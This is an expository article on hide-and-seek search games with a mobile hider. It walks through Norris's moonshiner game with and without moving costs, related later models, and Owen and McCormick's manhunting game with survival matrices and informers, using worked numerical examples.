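The hider can move much less if he saw where the searcher last looked. To restore the prior after a failed look at location i, he only needs to stay if he is at i and otherwise move to i with probability 1/V.

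In the example with three locations, suppose a look at location 3 fails.

| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the look | 2/9 | 3/9 | 4/9 |
| After it fails | 2/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| After the hider's possible move | 2/9 | 3/9 | 4/9 |

If he is at location 1 or 2, he moves to location 3 with probability 1/9. The chance that he is at one of those two is 5/8, so he moves with overall probability 5/72, or about 7 per cent. If he instead drew a fresh location from the prior, he would move with probability 47/72, or about 65 per cent. Both methods restore the prior, so he has no reason to prefer either when moves are free. If each move carries a penalty, he should prefer the first method because he moves less often.

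The moonshiner's spies do not raise the value of the game, because the first method works without any knowledge of the looks. Norris still gives his hider this knowledge, and it becomes useful if the searcher plays badly. In Washburn's *Search-Evasion Game in a Fixed Region* (1980), an evader who moves about a region also knows where every past trap was.

### Why the searcher ignores her own failures

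A failed look still gives the searcher evidence about where the hider was. In the example above, she can conclude that he was less likely to be at location 3 than she had thought. But he can move before she looks again, so the probability that he is there returns to 4/9, and the evidence doesn't help her choose where to look next.

This is why her search can be, and has to be, memoryless, with every look drawn from the same probabilities. Suppose that after some run of failures she would look at location i with a probability below y_i. A hider who has watched her can go there for that one look, which finds him with some probability p smaller than 1/V, and then return to his optimal strategy. Counting from that look, the expected number of looks is 1 + (1 − p)V, which is more than V.

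A search strategy that is optimal against an immobile hider can do very badly against one who moves. Suppose there are two locations, and a look always finds the hider if he is there. Tossing a coin to decide which location to search first is optimal against an immobile hider. Suppose the searcher does the same against a hider who moves, and keeps alternating between the locations if her second look fails. If her first look fails, he moves to the location she has just searched. She then looks in the one he has left, and if he keeps moving this way after each look, she never finds him.

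She might instead toss a coin before every pair of looks. The first look in each pair then finds him half the time, but the second never does, because he knows she will search the other place next and moves to the one she just searched. She needs three looks on average, compared with two if she tosses the coin before every look.

Nothing carries over from one look to the next, so the game is a series of separate contests. In each one, the hider and the searcher both choose a location, and they start again if she misses him. Hohzaki solves a single contest in which the reward for finding the hider depends on the location. If the reward at location i is q_i, both players choose locations in proportion to 1/q_i and the value is 1/V. Repeating the contest until it succeeds takes V looks on average. According to Hohzaki, a 1963 paper by Neuts already treated a repeated game of this kind.

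### When some looks take longer

Sakaguchi starts directly from the repetition in *Two-Sided Search Games*, whose abstract appears in the Journal of the Operations Research Society of Japan's *Contents and Abstracts* (1973). He assumes that the hider is memoryless and that the searcher does not learn, so that each has one fixed set of probabilities. His payoff includes a discount factor and a reward for finding the hider. Without these, and with the cost of a look at location i equal to the time t_i that it takes, it reduces to

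(t₁y₁ + … + t_n y_n) / (q₁h₁y₁ + … + q_n h_n y_n).

The expected search time is the average length of a look divided by the probability that a look succeeds.

The hider now chooses location i in proportion to t_i/q_i, which makes the chance of success per unit of time the same everywhere. The searcher still chooses it in proportion to 1/q_i. If she looked less often at a location because it was slow to search, he would simply stay there. The value is

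V = t₁/q₁ + t₂/q₂ + … + t_n/q_n.

The formula above assumes fixed probabilities, but neither player can do better by remembering the past. If the hider uses these fixed probabilities, a look that takes t_i succeeds with probability t_i/V, so the searcher spends V units of time per expected success in whatever order she looks. Each look by a searcher who uses her fixed probabilities has the same chance of success wherever the hider is.

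Suppose both detection probabilities are 1/2, and a look takes two hours at location 1 and one hour at location 2. The hider is at location 1 with probability 2/3 before every look, while the searcher tosses a fair coin to choose where to look. She needs an average of four looks, and the average look takes an hour and a half, so the search lasts six hours on average. If the hider could not move, it would last five hours and twenty minutes on average.

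Norris also lets the still earn different amounts in different places. If it earns r_i per unit of time at location i, the searcher's probabilities become proportional to r_i/q_i, and the hider's stay proportional to t_i/q_i. The searcher therefore looks more often where the still earns more. The hider doesn't favour those locations, because the more frequent looks offset the higher earnings, but he does favour locations where a look takes longer.

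### How much free movement is worth

Norris's game with detection probabilities of 0.488 and 0.5904 has a value of 3.222 looks if the hider cannot move, and 1/0.488 + 1/0.5904, or about 3.743, if he can move freely. In both versions of this game, the equalizing prior happens to be the worst case, so the hider starts at location 1 with probability 0.5475. The extra half a look comes entirely from his moving after each failed look to restore that prior.

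For n identical locations, letting the hider move after every failed look raises the value from n/q − (n − 1)/2 to n/q, an increase of (n − 1)/2 looks whatever the detection probability q. When looks never miss, the value rises from (n + 1)/2 to n because the searcher can no longer rule out locations she has already searched.

| Detection probabilities | Value if the hider cannot move | Value if he moves freely | Increase |
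|---|---|---|---|
| Five locations, all 0.1 | 48 | 50 | 4% |
| Two locations, both 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 14% |
| 0.488 and 0.5904 | 3.222 | 3.743 | 16% |
| 0.5 and 0.9375 | 2.491 | 3.067 | 23% |
| 0.5 and 1 | 2.4 | 3 | 25% |
| Five locations, all 1 | 3 | 5 | 67% |

The hider's proportional gain from moving is largest when looks are reliable. If a look at the right location usually fails anyway, a failed look is only weak evidence about where he is, so he gains little by moving to make it obsolete.

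Free movement can at most double the average search time. Suppose an immobile hider uses the equalizing prior. Measured from the start of the game, the first look at location i has probability t_i/V of finding him, and each later look there has a smaller probability. The searcher has therefore found him by time s with probability at most s/V. Even if she could maintain that maximum rate throughout, she would need V/2 on average, so the hider can secure at least half of V without moving. With n identical locations and perfect looks, the ratio of the mobile value to the immobile value is 2n/(n + 1), which approaches 2 as n grows.

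Free movement also removes the upper limit on the number of looks, which the average doesn't show. With five locations and perfect looks, a searcher is certain to find an immobile hider by the fifth look. Against a hider who moves, a memoryless searcher may look in the same place three times in a row, and the probability that she has not found the hider after five looks is (4/5)⁵, or about 33 per cent. After ten looks it is about 11 per cent.

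### A hider who need not move

Moving doesn't help the hider against a memoryless search. Each look finds him with probability 1/V wherever he is, so he lasts V looks on average even if he stays in one place for the whole game. Norris likewise says that the hider can get the full value without moving.

The hider benefits from being able to move, even if he never does. The searcher uses a memoryless search only because he might move. If she knew that Norris's moonshiner would stay put, she would go back to the seven-look cycles of the immobile game and find him in 3.222 looks instead of 3.743.

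However, the hider can't safely stay put forever. Never moving guarantees him only 3.222 looks, and he gets more only if the searcher fails to use what she learns from her failed looks. To guarantee 3.743 against any searcher, he has to restore the prior after every failed look. In Norris's example, if he is not in the place she has just searched, he moves there with probability 0.267.

### Latecomers and pauses

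Norris points out that memoryless search can also be useful in practice because it protects the searcher against several tricks that his model leaves out.

The hider might wait until the search has begun before setting up his still. If the searcher works through the locations in rounds, he could start in a place she has just finished searching. Waiting doesn't help him against a memoryless searcher, because whenever he starts, each look from then on has the same chance of finding him, and his expected profit is V looks' worth.

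He might also suspend production for a while and stay where he is. This doesn't help him, even if a look can't find an idle still, because he earns nothing during the pause and his prospects when he resumes are the same as before. He also doesn't gain if the cost of a move comes later, as a period of reduced earnings, instead of all at once. Norris expected a game with delayed costs to be extremely difficult to solve, but the searcher can hold the hider to V without solving it. She can also do this without knowing what a move costs him.

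In these richer games, memoryless search gives the searcher a ceiling on the hider's profit that she can calculate from the detection probabilities and search times alone. Norris does not claim that this way of searching is optimal. If moving is expensive or the hider's other tricks are weak, the searcher may be able to do better by using what she has learned.

The agent can also use that ceiling to work out how large a fine would deter the moonshiner. Suppose he pays the same fine wherever she catches him. His expected profit is then V minus the fine. In Norris's example, if the fine is more than 3.743 days' profit, he should expect to lose money wherever he puts the still and however often he moves it, so he does better not to start.

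## What if each move costs the hider something?

Norris mainly set out to study a game in which the hider can move after any failed look. The hider's payoff is the number of looks the search lasts, minus the moving cost μ for each move.

Norris solved this game exactly for two locations. For three or more he found only partial solutions, even when the locations are identical.

### Moving no more than necessary

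Let h be the probability that the hider is at location 1. Drawing a fresh location before every look, which did no harm when moves were free, is now wasteful. To lower h from 0.7 to 0.6, the hider should stay if he is at location 2 and move with probability 1/7 if he is at location 1. His overall probability of moving is then 0.1, compared with 0.46 if he draws a fresh location.

The hider should leave a location only to lower the probability that he is there, which Norris calls the efficient-move condition. Under this condition, changing the prior from h to h′ costs him μ|h′ − h| on average.

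### Two equations

Each turn has two stages. First the hider may move, and then the searcher looks. As in the simpler games, Norris makes the hider announce his prior, and he then defines a separate payoff function for each stage. Let B(h) be the hider's expected future payoff before his chance to move, and A(h) his expected future payoff after it, when the searcher is about to look. (Norris writes U and U′.)

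The searcher chooses the look that leaves the hider with less, so A(h) is the smaller of

1 + (1 − hq₁) · B( h(1 − q₁) / (1 − hq₁) ), if she looks at location 1, and

1 + (1 − (1 − h)q₂) · B( h / (1 − (1 − h)q₂) ), if she looks at location 2.

In each line, the 1 is the hider's income during the look. The next factor is the probability that the look fails, and the fraction inside B is the prior after that failure, by Bayes' rule. The hider then chooses the prior that suits him best after paying for the change:

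B(h) = the maximum over h′ of A(h′) − μ|h′ − h|.

Norris proves that exactly one pair of functions satisfies both equations. To do so, he stops the game after a fixed number of looks, gives a surviving hider a fixed reward, and then lets the number of looks grow.

### The no-move region

A is concave, like the envelope in the game without moves. Its slope at h is the expected payoff of a hider at location 1 minus that of a hider at location 2, when the searcher plays her best response to h. If the slope is greater than μ, a hider at location 2 gains by moving to location 1, even after subtracting μ for the move. If the slope is less than −μ, a hider at location 1 gains by moving to location 2. Between these limits, a hider at either location does better to stay.

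Since A is concave, its slope falls as h rises, so the priors at which the hider should stay put form a single interval, which Norris calls the no-move region. While h is inside this region, the hider lets the searcher's failed looks change it. If a look pushes h outside, he moves with just enough probability to bring it back to the nearest edge. Shifting h further would cost him μ per unit of probability but gain him less.

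Norris's usual two locations have detection probabilities of 0.488 and 0.5904. If a move costs 1.3, the no-move region runs from 0.482 to 0.694. The hider starts at location 1 with probability 0.538, where the searcher does equally well by looking in either place. (Norris's text prints 0.528 at one point, but his table and equations give 0.538.) The game can then develop as follows.

| h before the look | Look that fails | h after the failure | What the hider does | h before the next look |
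|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.538 (tie) | 1 | 0.373 | if at 2, moves with probability 0.173 | 0.482 |
| 0.482 | 2 | 0.694 | stays | 0.694 |
| 0.694 | 1 | 0.538 | stays | 0.538 (tie) |
| 0.538 (tie) | 2 | 0.740 | if at 1, moves with probability 0.061 | 0.694 |

After a failed search of location 1, the hider lets h stay at 0.482, whereas he would return it to his starting prior if moves were free. He therefore moves much less often. If both players play optimally, he averages about 0.5 moves per search when moving costs almost nothing and about 0.1 when it costs 1.3.

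### How the searcher responds

In this example the searcher returns to a tie after either of two short sequences of looks, 1, 2, 1 or 2, 1. Her whole search is a chain of these two blocks. At each tie she chooses the next one at random, with probabilities that depend on the block she has just finished:

| Block just finished | Next block is 1, 2, 1 | Next block is 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (start of the search) | 0.652 | 0.348 |
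| 1, 2, 1 | 0.158 | 0.842 |
| 2, 1 | 0.433 | 0.567 |

The two cycles she uses against an immobile hider consist of the same blocks, one of 1, 2, 1 and two of 2, 1. The cycle 1212121 puts the longer block first, and 2112121 puts it in the middle. Against a hider who can pay to move, she has to keep randomising instead of choosing once at the start, because he could exploit a fixed pattern once he recognised it.

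The searcher's probabilities make the hider indifferent about the moves in his own strategy. Suppose she opens a block by looking at location 1 and doesn't find him. He can then expect a further 3.856 if he is at location 1 and 2.556 if he is at location 2. The difference is 1.3, the cost of moving. If she opens with a failed look at location 2 instead, the figures are 2.747 at location 1 and 4.047 at location 2, and the difference is again 1.3. In either case the hider gains nothing by moving, as in the game with free moves.

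Norris generates the search with a finite Markov process, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state consists of a position within a block and the information needed to choose the next block. With two locations, finitely many states are enough because h moves back and forth along a line and the no-move region has only two edges. Whenever the hider may have moved, h is at one of those edges, and a fixed number of looks then returns it to the tie, so the searcher doesn't need to know what happened before the last reset.

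For some detection probabilities, the prior in the immobile game never returns exactly to its starting point. When the cost of moving is low enough, the hider's moves reset the prior, so Norris can solve the game exactly in these cases too.

### When moving is too expensive

As μ rises, the no-move region widens and the value falls. For the same two locations, Norris gives these values:

| Moving cost μ | Value |
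|---|---|
| 0 | 3.743 |
| 0.903 | 3.297 |
| 1.170 | 3.256 |
| 1.393 | 3.234 |
| 1.541 | 3.227 |
| 1.913 or more | 3.222 |

As the cost of each move rises, the hider loses most of the benefit of moving early on. At a cost of 0.903, he has already lost 86 per cent of the half look that free movement gave him.

The form of the optimal strategies changes at each cost in the table. Below a cost of 0.903, the no-move region is a single point, so the hider restores the same prior after every look, and the searcher's next look depends only on her last one. In the next three intervals, she has to remember her last two, four and six looks respectively.

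If each move costs the hider more than 1.913 looks, the searcher can use her strategy from the immobile game, and the hider does best never to move. Norris calls this threshold the prohibitive cost. It is the largest difference in expected remaining looks between the two locations at any point in her search for an immobile hider. That difference occurs just after she has begun the cycle 2112121 with a failed look at location 2. A hider there can expect to last another 4.461 looks, compared with 2.549 for a hider at location 1. Moving from 1 to 2 at that moment gains him 1.913 looks (the rounded figures differ by 1.912), so the move would be well worth making at a cost of 1.3. At a cost above 1.913, he gains nothing by moving, even if he knows every look she is going to make.

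If both locations have perfect detection, the prohibitive cost is 1. When the searcher alternates between them, the hider adds one look to the search by moving out of the location she will search next.

If only one location has perfect detection, no finite moving cost is high enough to rule out moves. Suppose looks never miss at location 2 but can miss at location 1. A searcher who believed the hider would not move would look at location 2 once and never return. A hider at location 1 could then move to location 2 and never be found, which would be worth any finite cost to him. So however high the cost, the searcher has to return to location 2 from time to time.

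### Three identical locations

The simplest game with more than two locations has three identical ones, each with detection probability q. If moves are free, the value is 3/q, and if the hider cannot move, the value is 3/q − 1.

For μ between 0 and 1, the hider restores the uniform prior after every failed look. After a failure at location i, he is there with probability (1 − q)/(3 − q) and at each of the other two with probability 1/(3 − q). If he is not at i, he moves there with probability q/3, which makes all three probabilities equal again. If q = 1/2, for example, a failed look changes the probabilities from 1/3 each to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and a hider at either of the other locations moves to the one just searched with probability 1/6.

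The search lasts 3/q looks on average, so (3 − q)/q of them fail. After each failure he moves with overall probability 2q/(3(3 − q)). Multiplying the two gives an average of 2/3 of a move per search, whatever q is, so he can guarantee

3/q − 2μ/3.

The searcher can hold him to the same amount. She starts at a random location. After every failure she looks in the same place again with probability

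y = (1 − μ)/(3 − μ),

and otherwise chooses one of the other two with equal probability. A hider in the place she has just searched can then expect a further 3/q, and a hider anywhere else can expect 3/q − μ. To check the first figure, consider what happens to a hider who stays in the place just searched. She looks there again with probability y, and if she misses he is in the same position as before. With probability 1 − y she looks elsewhere, and his expectation falls to 3/q − μ. So his expectation has to satisfy

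3/q = 1 + y(1 − q)(3/q) + (1 − y)(3/q − μ),

which gives the formula for y. The two expectations differ by μ, so he is indifferent between staying where he is and paying to move to the place she has just searched.

When moves cost nothing, y is 1/3 and the search is memoryless. As the cost of moving rises, the searcher repeats her last look less often, because the hider is less willing to move to the place she has just searched. At μ = 1 she never repeats her last look.

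At μ = 2, the hider no longer has any reason to move. Against an immobile hider, the searcher can search the three locations in a fixed cyclic order. The hider's best move against this order is from the location she will search next to the one she has just searched. His location is then third in her order instead of first, so he gains two looks.

For q = 1/2 the results are:

| Moving cost μ | Value | Probability that she repeats her last look |
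|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 5.667 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 5.333 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 5.148 | 0 |
| 2 or more | 5 | 0 |

### Why a finite process fails between 1 and 2

Once μ exceeds 1, the formula for y becomes negative, so both players need different strategies. The searcher won't search the same place twice in a row, so the hider no longer needs to restore the uniform prior and can let the place she has just searched become the least likely of the three.

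His new strategy is still fairly simple. Call her last two looks j and then i, and call the third location k. He moves only if he is at k, the place she has left alone for longest, and he moves only to i. He does this with probability

(3 − √(9 − 4q))/2,

or about 0.177 when q = 1/2. The probability that he is at i before the next look is then 0.292, and each of the other locations has probability 0.354. After the very first look there is no j, so he uses a separate rule. If he is not in the place she has searched, he goes there with probability 0.114.

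The searcher's obvious reply, choosing between j and k according to her last two looks, is not optimal. If she goes to k with probability 1/(3 − μ) and back to j otherwise, a hider at k is indifferent about moving to i, as he should be. But after her first look, the two unsearched locations are exactly alike, so she has to choose between them with equal probability. For q = 1/2 and μ = 1.5, a hider in the place she has just searched can then expect a further payoff worth 6 looks, and a hider elsewhere can expect 4.75. Moving to the searched place would gain him 1.25 at a cost of 1.5, a net loss of 0.25. His optimal strategy requires him to move sometimes at this point, so an optimal search can't leave him worse off for moving.

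Norris fixes this by making the searcher's probability of going to k depend on how many looks she has made. With q = 1/2 and μ = 1.5, she goes to k with probability 0.754 on her third look, 0.618 on her fourth and 0.693 on her fifth. The probabilities keep oscillating around 2/3 by smaller and smaller amounts, without ever settling into a repeating pattern. She therefore has to count her looks for as long as the search lasts, which no process with finitely many states can do.

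This repair works only up to a certain cost, about 1.80 when q = 1/2. Above that cost, the probability for her third look would have to exceed 1, so she has to make some early looks in a fixed order before she starts to randomise in this way. This opening phase keeps getting longer as μ approaches 2. Norris divides the range from 1 to 2 into infinitely many intervals, each with a different opening, and solves only the first.

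The same difficulty arises with more locations or unequal ones. The prior then moves through a triangle or a higher-dimensional space, and it can leave the no-move region in many places. The searcher has to make the hider indifferent about every move his strategy requires, but a finite process doesn't give her enough probabilities to adjust. In the lowest range of costs, however, the hider always returns to the same prior, and the searcher needs to remember only her last look, whatever the number of locations. For higher costs, Norris considered the chances of an exact solution "slight, if not out of the question".

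### A searcher with a short memory

Norris suggested an approximation in which the searcher remembers only her last m looks, but left it for others to develop. Her search is then a finite Markov process with one state for each sequence of looks she can remember, and a nonlinear optimisation routine has to find the look probabilities that hold the hider to the lowest payoff. As m grows, the result approaches the true optimum.

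The number of states can grow quickly. With n locations and a memory of m looks, there are up to nᵐ states, plus some extra for the start of the search. Three locations and a memory of five looks give 243, plus 121 for the start. Norris hoped to reduce this number by solving the problem for short memories first. If a searcher with a short memory never makes a certain look after a certain sequence, he thought it likely, but did not prove, that one with a longer memory never makes it either. The corresponding states could then be removed.

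In the three-location game a short memory costs the searcher very little. The flawed search based on her last two looks holds the hider to

3/q − (1 + μ)/3,

which is 5.167 when q = 1/2 and μ = 1.5. The value is 5.148, so she loses only 0.4 per cent by not counting her looks. A memoryless search, which is optimal when moves are free, would hold him only to 6. One symmetrical example can't show that two looks are enough in general, but it does suggest that the lack of an exact solution may matter less in practice than in theory.

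### Later work

Hohzaki's survey lists Norris's game among those in which the hider doesn't move, and doesn't mention the moving cost. Later researchers mostly restricted the hider's movements without adding a cost for each move.

One option is to let the hider move in only one direction, as if moves were free that way and had infinite cost the other way. Nakai (1982), in *Contributions to the Theory of Optimal Search*, solves such a game for any number of locations. The hider starts at the highest-numbered location, and in each period he can stay or move to any lower number. The searcher has a fixed number of looks, and before each one she learns where he was in the previous period. This information makes the game much easier than Norris's, because she doesn't have to infer his past location from her failed looks. Nakai can work backwards from the last look, solving a small game at each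 stage.

Suppose there are two locations and two looks, and a look in the hider's location finds him with probability 1/2. The hider moves to location 1 with probability 3/5 before the first look, even though he can never leave it. The searcher looks there first with probability only 1/5, because a hider at location 1 is already in a weak position for the second look. The hider escapes both looks with probability 9/20, compared with 9/16 if he could move in both directions.

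Stewart (1981), in *A two-cell model of search for an evading target*, also studied one-way movement, but his hider is trying to reach a goal. According to Nakai, the hider has to pass through a row of locations before a deadline and can pause at only two of them. The hider's best strategy is to head for the goal as fast as possible. Stewart found the best search strategy only within a restricted class.

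A game can also limit the hider's total movement instead of directly reducing his payoff with each move. Hohzaki's *多段階の捜索割当ゲーム* ("multi-stage search allocation game") gives the hider a stock of energy that he uses up by moving, so each move reduces his freedom later. At each stage the searcher learns where he is and how much energy he has used, then decides how to divide her resources among the locations.

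In other games the searcher has travel costs. Nakai and Hohzaki both describe one such game, a 1980 game by Alan Washburn. In *Dynamic search games* (1991), by Thomas and Washburn, the searcher has a limited speed and the hider picks a new location after each look. He tends to choose places far from where she has just looked, because she needs time to reach them. In Norris's game the searcher can reach every location equally fast, so the hider instead moves to the place she has just searched. Thomas and Washburn used their theory to approximate a game with a dipping sonar.

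*Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route* (Surve, Bopardikar and colleagues, 2026) again includes a cost for moving but allows only one move. The hider conceals a treasure, and the searcher visits the locations one after another, finding the treasure for certain when she reaches it. The payoff is the distance she travels. After a set number of stops, the hider sees her route so far and can pay a cost c to move the treasure to a location she has not yet visited.

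How much moving helps the hider depends on whether the searcher expects it. Suppose there are three locations, each one unit from the others and from her starting point. If he couldn't move the treasure, she could play optimally by tossing a coin between the routes 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1, and she would travel two units on average. But her first stop reveals the rest of the route. If he hides the treasure at location 2 and sees her start at location 1, he can move it to location 3 and get 3 − c instead of 2. A searcher who expects this can choose at random among all six routes. After her first stop, she is equally likely to go to either remaining location next, so he has no reason to pay for a move.

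Surve and colleagues find the same pattern in general. The hider gains less when the searcher anticipates the move, and in their numerical examples he also gains less when the switching cost is higher or when he sees the route later. However, their searcher never returns to a location, so they have to forbid the hider from moving the treasure to a place she has already visited, which is the move he most wants to make in Norris's game.

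None of these models solves Norris's game for three or more locations at intermediate movement costs. When the cost is high enough that the hider never moves, the game becomes one with an immobile hider, and Clarkson and Lin's algorithm applies.

For intermediate costs, the most promising tool is the numerical algorithm in *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016). It applies to games in which the evader knows exactly where the pursuers are, while they have only a probability distribution for his position. Payoffs are discounted, so later ones count for less. The algorithm computes the value as a function of the pursuers' positions and that distribution, without storing the history of moves, and improves the function step by step. Norris's two equations have much the same structure, and he used a similar step-by-step method to prove that they have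 a solution. The algorithm was slow on large games, and the paper proposes calculating the function only at selected distributions to speed it up.

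## How did Owen and McCormick model a manhunt?

Norris's moonshiner pays for a move out of his profits. A fugitive also risks being caught on the way. In *Finding a moving fugitive*, Owen and McCormick (2008) include this risk in a game they call "manhunting". The hider can move between locations at will, and the searcher can search any location where he could be. The payoff is the time to capture, which the hider wants to maximize and the searcher wants to minimize, so the game is zero-sum.

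Some locations protect the hider better than others. When he chooses one, he has to weigh three dangers: the searcher may discover him there, someone may betray him, or he may be captured while moving. Norris's game has only the first. The searcher controls that danger by deciding where to look, but the hider brings the other two on himself by where he stays and how often he moves. According to Hohzaki, the risk that someone informs on the fugitive grows the longer he stays in one place. (Hohzaki also describes the search space as continuous, whereas Owen and McCormick's abstract has the searcher choosing among cells.)

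### The survival matrix

The keywords of Owen and McCormick's paper include "Markov process" and "Frobenius eigenvector". Both are standard tools for studying a process that continues until some event ends it, such as a fugitive's time at large.

Suppose both players use fixed probabilities for searching and moving. Let m_ij be the probability that a hider who is at location i now will be free and at location j one round later. These numbers form the survival matrix. Each row adds up to less than 1, and the shortfall in row i is the probability that a hider at location i is caught in that round, whether by a search, through an informer or while moving.

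Here is an invented example with two locations:

| | Free and at 1 next round | Free and at 2 next round | Captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 1 now | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| At 2 now | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Let t₁ and t₂ be the expected number of rounds to capture from each location, counting the round in which it happens. Then

t₁ = 1 + 0.6t₁ + 0.3t₂ and t₂ = 1 + 0.2t₁ + 0.5t₂,

which gives 5.71 rounds from location 1 and 4.29 from location 2.

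The searcher can update his beliefs by starting with probability 1 that the hider is at location 1 and multiplying by the matrix once per round. Dividing the results by the probability that the hider is still free gives the probability that he is at each location.

| Rounds survived | Chance that he is still free | Chance that he is at 1, if free | Chance that he survives the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
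| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.812 |
| 3 | 0.609 | 0.522 | 0.804 |
| 4 | 0.490 | 0.508 | 0.802 |

The third column approaches 0.5 and the last approaches 0.8. They approach the same limits if he starts at location 2. To find the limits directly, look for whereabouts v that one round of the game multiplies by a constant:

vM = λv.

Here M is the survival matrix, v is a left eigenvector and λ is its eigenvalue. For this matrix, v = (0.5, 0.5) and λ = 0.8. If the hider is equally likely to be in either place, the probability that he is free and at location 1 after a round is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. For location 2 it is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5, also 0.4. He therefore survives the round with probability 0.8, and if he does, he is again equally likely to be in either place. The expected time to capture from this starting distribution is 1/(1 − 0.8)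 = 5 rounds.

The matrix has a second eigenvalue, 0.3, but only the largest matters in the long run. The largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector are named after Georg Frobenius. He extended earlier work by Oskar Perron to show that a matrix with no negative entries has a largest eigenvalue with an all-positive eigenvector if the hider can get from every location to every other, directly or in stages. If the hider can also sometimes stay where he is, the probabilities of his being at each location approach the proportions in that eigenvector.

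The eigenvector is a prior that a failed round leaves unchanged. Norris's hider with free moves deliberately produces such a prior. In the example with a value of nine looks, the left eigenvector is his prior of 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9. The eigenvalue is 8/9, which is his chance of surviving each look.

However, an eigenvector is not automatically a worst-case prior. The matrix above describes what happens if both players stick to certain strategies, but those strategies form an equilibrium only if neither player can gain by switching to another. The hider would rather start at location 1, where he can expect 5.71 rounds, than draw his starting point from the eigenvector. The searcher might gain by looking in one place more often, which would change the matrix and its eigenvector.

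### When moving can end the game

Another invented example, with just two identical locations, shows how the risk of capture in transit differs from Norris's moving cost. Suppose that a look at the right location succeeds with probability q and that each relocation ends in capture with probability ρ. The payoff is the number of looks before the hider is captured, whether by a look or in transit.

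The hider starts at either location with probability 1/2. After a failed look, if he is in the other location, he moves to the one just searched with probability

x = q/(2 − ρ).

Take q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, so that x is about 0.263. If the searcher looks at location 1, the survival matrix for that round has the rows (0.5, 0) and (0.237, 0.737). If she looks at location 2, the rows are (0.737, 0.237) and (0, 0.5). Both matrices have the left eigenvector (0.5, 0.5) and the eigenvalue 0.737, so her choice makes no difference. He survives each round with the same probability and can guarantee 3.8 looks on average, or in general

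(2 − ρ)/q.

The searcher can hold him to that number. She chooses her first look at random, and after each failure she looks in the same place again with probability

y = (q − 2ρ)/(2(q − ρ)),

which is 0.375 here. A hider in the place just searched can then expect four more looks, and a hider in the other place can expect 3.6. If he moves to the place just searched, he arrives with probability 0.9 and can then expect four looks, which is also worth 3.6. So he is indifferent about moving, as he was in Norris's game.

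The risk in this example has the same effect on the value as a moving cost of 0.4 looks, one tenth of the four looks the hider could expect after arriving. The value is 3.8 in both cases. With the moving cost, the search lasts four looks on average, and an average of 0.2 is deducted for moving. With the risk, the search lasts 3.8 looks on average, and one capture in twenty happens while the hider is moving.

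A fixed cost is the same however long the hider expects to last, whereas a risk costs him more when he has more time to lose. With two identical locations, Norris's prohibitive cost is one look for every value of q. The prohibitive risk is q/2, so it is lower when he is harder to find:

| Detection probability | Value if moves are free and safe | Value if each move carries a 5% risk | Value if he cannot move | Risk at which he stops moving |
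|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 9.75 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 5% |

A hider whose hideouts offer no protection should be willing to take a large risk on the road. If his hideouts are good, even a few roadblocks can keep him where he is. Stopping him from moving doesn't help the searcher much when q is small, since it saves her only half a look out of twenty.

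### Informers

The hider can be betrayed and captured even when the searcher is looking elsewhere. Suppose both locations have a detection probability of 0.5 and the hider can move without penalty or risk. In each round he spends at location 2, an informer turns him in with probability 0.1, which leads to his capture. Location 1 has no informers.

The hider should be at location 2 slightly more often than at location 1, with probability 0.526, even though the informers are there. The searcher looks there with probability only 0.421, because the informers give her a 0.1 chance of catching him at location 2 even when she looks at location 1. If he is at location 2, looking there raises her chance from 0.1 to 0.55. If he is at location 1, looking there raises it from 0 to 0.5, which is a larger gain. He therefore has to be at location 2 more often to stop her from concentrating on location 1.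 On average he lasts 3.45 rounds, compared with four if there were no informers.

If the probability of betrayal at location 2 is 0.5 or more, the hider should never go there, because he is no safer there than at location 1 even if the searcher always looks at location 1. In the earlier games, the worst-case prior gave every location some probability. Here he can rule out a location even though she never looks there, because informers would eventually betray him.

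The risk of betrayal can also give the hider a reason to move when the search does not. Against a memoryless search in Norris's game, he does just as well by never moving. Suppose that the searcher finds him with probability 0.1 in every round, wherever he is. The risk of betrayal is zero in his first round at a location, 2 per cent in his second, 4 per cent in his third, and so on, and it resets to zero whenever he moves. Each move carries a 5 per cent risk of capture.

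| How often he moves | Expected rounds to capture |
|---|---|
| Never | 5.98 |
| After every round | 6.90 |
| After every two rounds | 7.73 |
| After every three rounds | 7.73 |
| After every four rounds | 7.53 |

The best plan balances the two risks. To represent it, the survival matrix needs a separate row for each combination of location and length of stay, because a hider who has just arrived faces different odds from one who has been there for a week. A searcher who knew that the hider always moved after three rounds could try to exploit the pattern, so in a full game the hider might have to randomise how long he stays.

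### The later manhunting games

McCormick and Owen returned to the subject in *Manhunting* (2010), with a game they describe as simple in the subtitle. Their next version, *A composite game of hide and seek* (2019), cites both earlier papers. It keeps the differences between locations and the risk of betrayal, but the hider chooses one location and the searcher divides her resources among all of them. His probability of survival depends on his location and on how many resources she assigns to it.

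A small invented example shows how such a game can work. Let the hider's chance of survival at location i be

s_i e^(−r_i),

where s_i is his chance if the searcher spends nothing there, and r_i is the amount she spends. She has one unit to spend in total. At three locations, s_i is 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40. She spends 0.586 at the first, 0.414 at the second and nothing at the third. The hider then survives with probability 0.529 at either of the first two, so he has no reason to risk the third, where informers alone reduce his chances to 0.40. He chooses the first two with equal probability, because a little more spending would reduce his survival by the same proportion at both.

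McCormick and Owen solve their game completely when the hider can lie low. In a second version, he may have to carry out some activity, which creates a signal that the searcher has to distinguish from random noise. They use simulation to develop good strategies for that version. Hohzaki points out that false contacts are common in real searches but that few researchers have studied them.

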